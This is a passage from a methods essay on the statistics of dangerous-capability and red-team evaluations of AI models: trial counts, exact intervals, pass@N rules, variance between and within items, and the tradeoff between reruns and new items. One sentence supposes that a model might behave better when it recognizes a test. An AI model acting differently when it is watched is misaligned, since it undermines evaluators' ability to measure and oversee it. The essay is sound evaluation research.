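For 0.80 and 0.70, the numerator is 0.658 + 0.386 = 1.044. Dividing by the gap of 0.10 and squaring gives about 110 trials. The same calculation for other lower rates, with 80% still the rate to exclude, gives these results:

| Lower rate | Trials needed | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 30 | 68% |
| 70% | about 110 | 74% |
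| 75% | about 420 | 77% |
| 77% | about 1,140 | 78% |
| 79% | about 10,000 | 79.3% |

If the gap between a model's success rate and the cutoff shrinks from ten percentage points to three, a verdict needs about ten times as many trials. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises being less confident that a model lacks a capability as its results approach a threshold.

The score needed to rule out a true rate of 80% is lower than 80% in every row, because a model whose true rate is 80% scores below 80% about half the time. With 110 trials, the score must be below about 74%.

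Changing which error gets the stricter limit mostly moves the cutoff. To distinguish a success rate of 70% from one of 80%, an evaluator who limits missed capabilities to 5% and false alarms to 20% needs about 110 trials and a cutoff of 74%. Swapping the two limits raises the number of trials to about 120 and the cutoff to 77%. Limiting both errors to 5% takes about 200 trials.

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.5 solved too many problems in Anthropic's software test (21 of 45) for us to conclude firmly that its true success rate is below Anthropic's 50% cutoff. If the problems count as 45 independent trials, ruling out a true rate of 50% with a 5% chance of error requires 16 or fewer solutions (36%). Any count from 17 to 22 would be below the cutoff but would not rule out a true rate of 50%.

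### Exact intervals for small sets

The normal approximation works poorly with few trials, especially when the score is near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using it for small benchmarks. The CLT is the Central Limit Theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the score itself. If a model succeeds in 0 of 20 trials, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's success rate.

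Bowyer and colleagues drew true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, a 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the true rate at which a score at or below the observed one would have a 5% probability. Any higher rate is ruled out. With no successes in *n* trials, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the zero-success formula solved for the rate instead of the number of trials.

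Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 30 trials. Three common methods give these one-sided upper limits:

| Method | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 14.2% |
| Wilson | 18.3% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 19.5% |

If the rate to exclude is 15%, only the normal method rules it out. But a model with a true rate of exactly 15% has about a 15% chance of two or fewer successes in 30 trials, three times the error the evaluator agreed to tolerate. An evaluator using the normal method here would miss the capability because the interval was too short.

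Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects the bell-curve method for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. They consider exact intervals too wide, which is a fair objection when the goal is to describe a model's ability as precisely as possible. For ruling out a dangerous capability, though, the exact method has an advantage because its error rate never exceeds the stated limit when the trials are independent, while the other two meet that limit only approximately. The extra width causes some false alarms. When no trial succeeds, the Bayesian and exact methods hardly differ, needing 58 and 59 trials respectively to exclude a 5% success rate.

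Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* (2024) recommended the Central Limit Theorem, but it was written for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for benchmarks with thousands, so the two papers differ mostly on how large a typical evaluation is. Many dangerous-capability tests have a few dozen items or fewer, and for those Bowyer and colleagues' advice is safer.

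*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, makes a suitably modest claim from a small sample. In a control condition with nothing to detect, the evaluator made no false detections across 20 components. The exact upper limit on the false-detection rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. Dividing the same data more finely gave 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper reports that figure only as a description and bases its verdict on the 20 components. It also states that the result doesn't show the evaluator to be free of false positives, or cover kinds of component outside the sample.

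### Testing for absence

One success shows that a model can do something, but a lack of successes doesn't show that it can't. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this asymmetry into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's true success rate is at least *p*₀, and may conclude that the rate is below *p*₀ only if *k* or fewer successes in *n* trials would be improbable under that assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact versions of the test for small samples, along with power curves, which give the chance of reaching that conclusion at each possible true rate.

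Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. An evaluator who keeps to the 5% rule but runs too few trials will be unable to rule anything out. Low power becomes dangerous when evaluators reverse the burden of proof and treat the lack of clear evidence for a capability as evidence that the model lacks it, because running fewer trials then makes it easier to clear the model.

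Developers usually test for several capabilities at once, which raises the chance of missing at least one. If a model's true success rate on each of ten capabilities is exactly the rate to exclude, ten independent tests with a 5% error limit each have a 40% chance of missing at least one capability. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten gets a limit of 0.5%. Excluding a 5% success rate with no successes then takes 104 trials per capability instead of 59. The limit is ten times stricter but needs less than twice as many trials, because the number of trials grows only logarithmically as the error limit shrinks.

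The other correction, due to Simes, is less strict. For each capability, the evaluator calculates how probable a score as low as the model's would be if the capability were present, then ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest. The evaluator compares the smallest with the Bonferroni limit of 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. Meeting any one of these limits shows only that the model lacks *at least one* of the ten capabilities, so verdicts on individual capabilities need further steps.

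Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. A developer who drops a safeguard for each capability that a test rules out is making ten separate decisions, and the errors accumulate. But if the developer will release a model only after ruling out all ten capabilities, no correction is needed to protect against a wrong release. A model with any of the capabilities could be released only if that capability were wrongly ruled out, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

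Requiring ten favorable verdicts makes false alarms more common. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a model that lacks all ten capabilities gets ten favorable verdicts only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require nearly 98% power on each test.

An evaluator may need to measure one capability in several settings, such as different kinds of computer network. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that if the settings have nothing in common, the number of trials needed to estimate every success rate within a given margin grows at least in proportion to the number of settings. This is true even if the evaluator wants only the worst rate, since any of the settings might be the worst. If the settings share many of the same tasks, however, the evaluator can sample from a common pool and reweight the results for each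 setting. The number of trials then grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

### How little a clean result proves about rare events

A test with no successes is most misleading when the success rate that matters is very low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) covers red-team tests, in which evaluators try to get a model to produce harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to successes at a dangerous task. If a model gives no harmful response to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public test, its harm rate on such prompts is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still give no harmful responses 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time.

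Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the model is unsafe by its probability if the model is acceptable. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" means 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean responses is 0.77. A reader who began with even odds should therefore lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. One harmful response among the 520 would have raised it to about 61%.

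A clean result is much more informative at higher rates. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, 520 clean responses reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly 14. Even a result with one harmful response in 520 would lower those odds, because a model at 1% should produce about five.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials different standards of proof require. The last two rows again compare the unsafe rate with half that rate.

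| Standard of proof | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of clearing a model at the unsafe rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who started from even odds that the model was safe and considered releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty if the rate that matters is 1% but far too few if it is 0.01%.

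Setting the "acceptable" rate at half the unsafe rate is somewhat arbitrary, and it raises the number of trials in the last two rows. Those standards would need about half as many trials if an acceptable model never produced harm. But even 46,000 trials is more than twenty times the size of the largest suite, so the conclusion about rare events still holds.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. According to Kaur, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the power is 23%. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but much too small to show that the rate has halved since the last version.

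Evaluators can get stronger evidence without adding prompts, which may be the worst method for rare events. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would draw out the harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign failed, the odds that the model is unsafe would fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

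These percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. An evaluator would need to run the campaign on a reference model known to have the capability, which companies rarely report doing, and also find out how often the campaign gives a positive result on acceptable models. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, results from the reference model may overstate how effective the campaign is. The whole campaign also counts as only one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message is adapted to the last reply and so the messages aren't independent.

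Sampling cannot establish that a model *never* does something. Wu and colleagues prove that for some large families of structured tasks, no testing method that sees only a model's answers can reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that gets *M* inputs wrong, unless the number of tests is roughly the total number of possible inputs divided by *M*. This limit holds however skillfully the evaluator chooses the inputs. A claim that a behavior is absent therefore has to state a maximum rate, unless something other than test results supports it.

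### Scoring rules that are not averages

The calculations so far treat the score as the share of trials that succeed, but some evaluations count an item as solved if any of several attempts works. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| True rate per attempt | *N* = 5 | *N* = 30 | *N* = 75 | *N* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
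| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 53% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model with a true success rate of 5% per attempt will usually be scored as unable to do the task if it gets five attempts and as able if it gets thirty. In effect, the number of attempts sets a cutoff on the success rate per attempt. A model has an even chance of solving the item at least once when its success rate is about 0.7 divided by the number of attempts, which is nearly 7% for ten attempts and 0.35% for 200.

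Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a cybersecurity challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The early Gemini 2.0 models had 10 to 30 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200 and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. Google DeepMind says it raised the number for newer models to pick up successes on difficult tasks, and it warns that changes in attempts, step limits and tools prevent a strict comparison.

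Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, so extra attempts can't explain the improvement over it, though better tools may explain some of it. Readers can't tell from "11 of 12" whether the model solved a typical challenge once or 70 times in 75 attempts. Publishing the number of successes for each challenge would show this and let readers recalculate the result for any number of attempts.

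Google DeepMind then cited Gemini 3 Pro's failure to solve any of 13 newer challenges, each a complete simulated attack, as evidence that the model was still below the capability threshold. If each challenge had 75 attempts, the zero-success formula puts the model's average success rate on these 13 below about 0.3% per attempt. For similar attacks in general, the sample size is 13 challenges rather than 975 attempts. Solving none of the 13 is consistent with being able to solve up to 21% of such challenges, given the same number of attempts at each.

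Counting any success makes sense if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize what works. A hacker usually knows when an attack has succeeded. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not know which of thirty versions is correct until long after choosing one, so the average is a better guide. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction in its tests of AI research. It counts the agent's best score from 16 attempts at each task, except on one task where it uses the average because the agent can't see its own scores and so couldn't pick out its best attempt.

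A best score is also harder to estimate than an average. Google DeepMind ran each research task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from those runs and took the highest score in each sample. If the draws were with replacement, as is usual in this method, the best run would appear in about half of the samples and set the result in each of them. One lucky run can therefore strongly affect both the final score and its error bars.

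Anthropic avoided some of this by applying its cutoffs for the RNA design test to the mean of Claude Mythos 5.1's eight attempts. One attempt beat the best human at prediction, but the exact 95% interval for how often that would happen runs from 0.3% to 53%. The design score still depends on a maximum, because each attempt is scored by its best sequence. Anthropic has since found that the median sequence better separates recent models, but it kept the old measure for its cutoffs to keep results comparable.

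The number of attempts per item can also make a published count hard to interpret. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The count gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts affected. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

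Some evaluations use the opposite rule and require success on every target, which makes missed capabilities much more likely. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of ten targets and the results are independent, it succeeds on all ten only 35% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each target to succeed on all ten half the time, and a 99.5% chance to do so 95% of the time. A model that could help an attacker with any given pathogen nine times out of ten would be extremely dangerous, but it would usually score below the cutoff under this rule.

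The results are unlikely to be independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will tend to fail on several targets together. This correlation raises the chance of success on all ten above 35%, but not above 90%, the chance of success on a single target.

A test can also combine the two rules. In Anthropic's test of evading DNA screening, the cutoff was success on all ten pathogens by at least one method. If a model has a 30% chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, it would almost never succeed on all ten with one attempt per pathogen. It would do so 16% of the time with five attempts per pathogen and 75% of the time with ten.

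## Whether to add items or rerun the same ones

An evaluator who can run 500 trials could give a model 500 items once each or 100 items five times each. The two plans are about equally precise for estimating the model's average score on the chosen items. The first is much better for estimating its performance across the whole domain, because reruns cannot correct for an unlucky choice of items.

### The variance of a score

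Suppose an evaluator draws *N* items from a domain and gives the model *R* trials at each. On item *i* the model has some probability of success, *p*ᵢ. The average of these probabilities over the whole domain is *μ*, the model's true score for the domain target. Two variance components describe how the results vary:

- The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of *p*ᵢ across the domain. It is large if the model nearly always solves some items and almost never solves others.
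- The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong trial. An item contributes most when the model solves it half the time, and nothing when the model always or never solves it.

The model's average on one item can differ from *μ* for two reasons. The item may be easier or harder than most, which contributes σ_b². The model may also have been lucky or unlucky on its *R* trials, and averaging over independent trials reduces that variance to σ_w²/*R*. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over *N* independently drawn items then divides the sum by *N*:

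variance of the score = ( σ_b² + σ_w² / *R* ) / *N*

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding items shrinks both terms, but rerunning the same items shrinks only the second, because an item that is unusually hard for the model stays hard however often it is attempted. With one trial per item, the formula reduces to the binomial one, because for right-or-wrong trials σ_b² + σ_w² = *μ*(1 − *μ*).

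For the fixed-set target, the choice of items involves no luck, so the first term disappears:

variance for the fixed set = σ_w² / ( *N* × *R* )

Take a model with a true score of 0.6, a between-item variance of 0.18 and a within-item variance of 0.06.

| Items | Trials per item | Standard error, domain | Standard error, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
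| 100 | Endless | 0.042 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.155 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.139 | 0.035 |
| 10 | Endless | 0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.310 | 0.077 |
| 2 | Endless | 0.300 | 0 |

With 100 items attempted once each, the domain standard error is 0.049. Adding 400 reruns of those items lowers it to 0.044, while adding 100 new items lowers it to 0.035. Even unlimited reruns of the original 100 items would give a less precise estimate than 134 items attempted once.

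### Evaluations with two or ten items

Long agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, often have only a few items. With two items like those in the example, the domain standard error is at least 30 percentage points, so almost no cutoff would give a reliable verdict about the domain.

The standard error is also hard to estimate from so few items. The evaluator has to infer the between-item variance from differences between items, and two items provide only one difference. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, but it extends 2.3 if the evaluator estimates the standard error from ten items, and 12.7 with two items.

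Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks. Anthropic compares each score with a separate cutoff and does not average them. If the two scores were treated as a sample of such tasks, their mean would be 0.84 and the estimated standard error only 0.03, but the 95% interval would run from 0.46 to well past the top of the scale. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package, evalstats, that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

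Rerunning just two items many times can still measure performance on those items precisely. With 50 trials of each, the fixed-set standard error in the example is 2.4 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) goes further, using a single coding task and 52 runs for every pairing it tests. A developer with two long tasks can therefore make a firm claim about those tasks, but needs some other basis, such as expert judgment, for claiming that other tasks would give similar results.

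### The error from pooling trials

A common mistake is to enter all *N* × *R* trials into the binomial formula as if they were independent. For 100 items with five trials each, that gives a standard error of √(0.24 / 500) = 0.022. This is half the correct figure for the domain (0.044) and twice the correct figure for the fixed set (0.011).

Statisticians call the factor by which pooling understates the domain variance the design effect:

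design effect = 1 + ( *R* − 1 ) × ρ, where ρ = σ_b² / ( σ_b² + σ_w² )

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which also serves as a reliability coefficient. In the example it is 0.75, so the design effect is 4 and the 500 trials give the same precision as 125 independent ones.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 software problems. The model solved 47%, just below the 50% cutoff. If the score averages ten trials per problem and ρ is also 0.75 there, the domain standard error is about 6.5 points, which puts the score only half a standard error below the cutoff. The fixed-set standard error is about 1.2 points, which puts the score nearly three standard errors below. The finding that the model falls below the cutoff would then be fairly secure for those 45 problems but very uncertain for software problems of that kind.

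### What reruns achieved on coding problems

The value of reruns depends on the ratio of the two variance components. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this ratio for 16 models from five providers. In March 2026 they took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a programming-exercise website. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's own judge marked the programs. After dropping one problem with missing responses, they had 15,840 results on 99 problems. The medians below are for the more detailed prompt and cover 14 models, excluding two that ran with inconsistent settings.

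Zhou and colleagues calculate the largest factor by which reruns can reduce a score's variance. This factor, 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², is the variance with one trial per item divided by the variance with unlimited trials. It ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefited most. Running the median model once on each of 34% more problems would narrow its interval as much as unlimited reruns.

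Reruns helped so little because they mostly repeated the first result. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either all five times or not at all.

As in the worked example, pooled intervals were too narrow for the domain and too wide for the fixed set. For the median model, the correct interval for the domain was 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one, which was 1.96 times as wide as the correct interval for the fixed set. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with variance components close to those in the example. Its pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, while the correct intervals were 18.2 points for the domain and 4.1 for the fixed set. In simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the true domain score only 60% to 72% of the time. An evaluator who used them to rule out a capability would miss it far more often than the stated error rate implies.

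Zhou and colleagues do not generalize these figures. They tested one benchmark at a single, fairly low temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The models wrote each program in a single response, without using tools. The benchmark also had few problems that a given model solved only some of the time, and reruns help most on such problems. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a hypothetical case in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one trial per item, four trials halve the variance, and no number of trials can cut it below a third.

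### Agentic tasks

Results on agentic tasks might vary more between reruns, since a small early difference can change everything that follows. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this variation with 64 trials per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. They report ρ, and 1/ρ is the same limit that Zhou and colleagues calculated.

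| GAIA level | Model | Score | ρ | Largest possible reduction in variance | Largest possible narrowing of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 times | 25% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 1.3 times | 12% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 1.5 times | 19% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 1.3 times | 14% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 3.3 times | 45% |
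| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 1.6 times | 21% |

In most rows the limit is close to the range for LeetCode. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it solved occasionally but seldom reliably. A model that is just beginning to acquire a dangerous capability might show a similar pattern, and reruns would then be more useful. Some of the within-item variance may not come from the model being tested, though, because an AI model graded the answers and any attempt that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong.

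Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend the pooled formula for standard errors, but their own results don't follow it. They report an interval of about ±8.7 points for GPT-4o on Level 1, which fits the variation between questions. The pooled formula would have given ±1.4 points.

The best data on agentic coding come from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran coding agents ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. The standard deviation of the score between full runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

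That figure is the fixed-set standard error with one trial per item, so its square times 500 roughly estimates the within-item variance. One agent, using the model Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This implies a within-item variance of about 0.06 and a between-item variance of about 0.17, almost the same as in the worked example. Another agent, using DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its two components were about equal, so unlimited reruns could halve the variance of its score. Standard deviations from ten runs are imprecise, but other results from the same study are consistent with these estimates. The two agents had the same result in all five attempts on about 73% and 63% of tasks, compared with 80% on LeetCode.

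Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference about 36. Comparing one agent with a fixed cutoff takes about half as many runs, because the cutoff does not vary. These figures apply only to the fixed set of 500 tasks. As an estimate for the wider domain that the tasks represent, the Devstral-2 agent's score would still have a standard error of about 1.9 points after unlimited reruns, so rerunning the same tasks could not reliably show that the agent was two points from a cutoff.

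A model's score on a single task can vary much more between runs than its average over 500 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports one task on which the same model scored from 0 to 0.679 across runs with an identical starting state. An evaluation with only a handful of such tasks would need many reruns even to reach a verdict about those tasks alone.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make agents fully repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs at temperature zero still diverged early, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the computers' calculations. On one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before one used a slightly different phrase. That run ended with an incorrect fix, while the other solved the task.

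Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance, because this can just move variance from within items to between them. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise pick the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time will always pick it, and one that would pick it 40% of the time never will. In his example, the between-item variance triples, and the standard error with one trial per item stays the same. Changing the temperature can also change the true score. DeepSWE-preview's score with one kind of agent software fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a drop like that would bias the score downward, as weak elicitation does.

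### Related items

New items add less information if they resemble the old ones. Ten questions about one pathogen may all depend on the same piece of knowledge, much as ten trials at one question do. Miller adapted a method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to deal with this in AI evaluations. The evaluator groups related items into clusters, then adjusts the ordinary squared standard error:

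clustered variance = ordinary variance + ( sum over pairs of items in the same cluster of the product of their deviations from the mean ) / *N*²

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If items in a cluster tend to score above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When the items in each cluster always get the same score, a whole cluster counts as one observation. If the items' scores are unrelated, the adjustment is close to zero.

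Miller applied the method to three public benchmarks, using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One math problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage, but clustering tripled the standard error on one and barely changed it on the other. An evaluator therefore can't tell from how a test groups its questions how much clustering will change the standard error.

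The design effect gives a quick estimate for planning, using the number of items per cluster instead of the number of trials. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions, ten about each of 20 pathogens, and the correlation between results for the same pathogen is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 questions provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. Adding pathogens would help more than adding questions about the same 20.

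If the model attempts each question several times, clustering by pathogen also accounts for the reruns, because all attempts at a question belong to the same cluster. This method needs a fair number of clusters, since with only a few it tends to understate the standard error. *evalci* (2026) presents free software for such calculations, though it attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same items, when the increase came from related questions.

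### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical models are an alternative when data are scarce or have several levels, such as trials within items and items within topics. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UK AISI, recommends them for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points. The model treats the success rates on different topics as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the results. This moves the estimated success rate for a topic with few items toward the overall average, an effect called partial pooling. Estimates for topics with many items hardly change.

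Luettgau and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate is 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, close to the reasoning rate because most of the items test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two rates. Which estimate is better depends on the domain the test is meant to cover. Designers of a dangerous-capability test should decide how to weight each kind of item before they see the scores.

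Luettgau and colleagues also call conventional standard errors misleading because they are much narrower than the paper's own intervals, but this compares a single standard error with a 95% interval. The conventional 95% interval for the coding items would run from about 44% to 50%, almost the same as the paper's 44% to 49%. With thousands of items, the hierarchical model changes the estimate for each topic very little.

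Partial pooling can change the result a great deal when there are few items, and then its assumptions matter more. The evaluator has to specify in advance how much success rates are likely to differ across topics, and two or three topics provide little evidence to correct a bad guess. Partial pooling also assumes that the topics are broadly alike. If a model does very well on one pathogen and badly on nine others, and each has only a few items, pooling will pull the high score down. That is sensible if the high score was luck, but it may instead reflect a real danger limited to that pathogen, so evaluators should report the unpooled result too.

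Evaluators can check whether pooling suits their data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analyzes a trial with five tasks, using some models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them. The researchers chose a hierarchical model because it best predicted results left out of the fitting.

NIST uses a related method to separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. It examined two sets of reasoning questions, and a group of models averaged about 83% on each. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from question to question. Questions about whether arguments were logically valid showed less consistency on each question and less variation between questions. Reruns would therefore help more on the logic questions.

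### When an item costs more than a trial

If every trial takes the same resources and adding items takes none, the best plan is to run one trial per item on as many items as resources allow. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 trials in which the variance between items is five times the variance within items. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items 40 times each.

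But items are seldom free. Experts have to write and check them, and a secret item may lose its value once it leaks. Suppose that each item costs *c*ᵢₜₑₘ to create and each trial costs *c*ₜᵣᵢₐₗ to run. A budget *B* then buys *N* = *B* / (*c*ᵢₜₑₘ + *R* × *c*ₜᵣᵢₐₗ) items. Putting this into the variance formula and minimizing over *R* gives the result that Zhou and colleagues use:

best *R* = √( ( σ_w² / σ_b² ) × ( *c*ᵢₜₑₘ / *c*ₜᵣᵢₐₗ ) )

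On their benchmark, five trials per problem would be best if creating a problem cost as much as running 70 to 90 trials. They say that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs as much as about 3.5 trials, which is where the formula gives *R* = 1. But trials come in whole numbers, so a second trial per problem is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven trials.

A long agentic task might cost $5,000 to build and $1,000 to attempt, a ratio of only 5. At that ratio, one trial per task would be best with the variances from the worked example, and three would be best with GPT-4o's variances on the hardest GAIA questions.

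Choosing a somewhat wrong number of trials widens the interval only slightly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if problems cost ten times the amount at which five trials is optimal, using five anyway would widen the interval by 1.3%. If problems cost a tenth of that amount, using five would widen it by 9%.

### A pilot and a budget

Before setting the budget, an evaluator can run a pilot with two or three trials per item to estimate the variance components. One trial per item is enough to estimate the domain standard error, but not to separate the variance components. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that an evaluator can't distinguish a model's particular difficulty with an item from chance without repeated trials.

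The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average over items of *R* / (*R* − 1) × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the share of trials the model got right on an item. The between-item variance is the variance of the *p̂* values minus σ_w²/*R*, which corrects for the part of their variation that is due to chance. Mustahsan and colleagues did not make this subtraction, and their estimate of ρ for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.43 with two trials per question but 0.30 with 64.

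In the earlier example of five items with three trials each, the within-item variance is 0.20. The item averages have a variance of 0.133, and subtracting 0.20 / 3 leaves a between-item variance of 0.067. The standard error of the 60% score is then about 16 points as an estimate for the whole domain and 12 points as an estimate for these five items alone. Five items are too few to make these estimates reliable, and with so few the subtraction can give a negative variance, which evaluators usually replace with zero.

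A larger pilot is still only a rough guide. Zhou and colleagues used half of their problems to estimate the limit on variance reduction, then compared the estimate with the value from the other half. The average error was about 0.26 with two trials per problem and about 0.2 with three. The median limit was 1.34, so a pilot can show only whether reruns would help a little or a lot.

Suppose a pilot gives the variances from the worked example, 0.18 and 0.06. The evaluator wants to rule out a true domain score of 60% with at most a 5% chance of missing the capability, and to have 80% power if the true score is 50%. The normal approximation requires a standard error of 0.10 / (1.645 + 0.842), or about 0.040. If an item costs $500 to create and $20 per trial, the options are:

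| Trials per item | Items needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | $77,480 |
| 2 | 130 | $70,200 |
| 3 | 124 | $69,440 |
| 5 | 119 | $71,400 |
| 10 | 116 | $81,200 |

Three trials per item is cheapest, but two or five would cost only slightly more. With fewer than 112 items, no number of reruns would be enough. An evaluator who has only 50 items must accept a higher error rate, allow a wider gap between the two scores, or limit the claim to those 50 items, in which case one trial per item would meet the requirement.

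If the items already exist, the evaluator should try every item once before rerunning any, because there is no further cost to create them. The evaluator should base the final plan on the variance components and the costs, not on whether the pilot score was above the cutoff.

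## Errors from prompts, graders, test software and human participants

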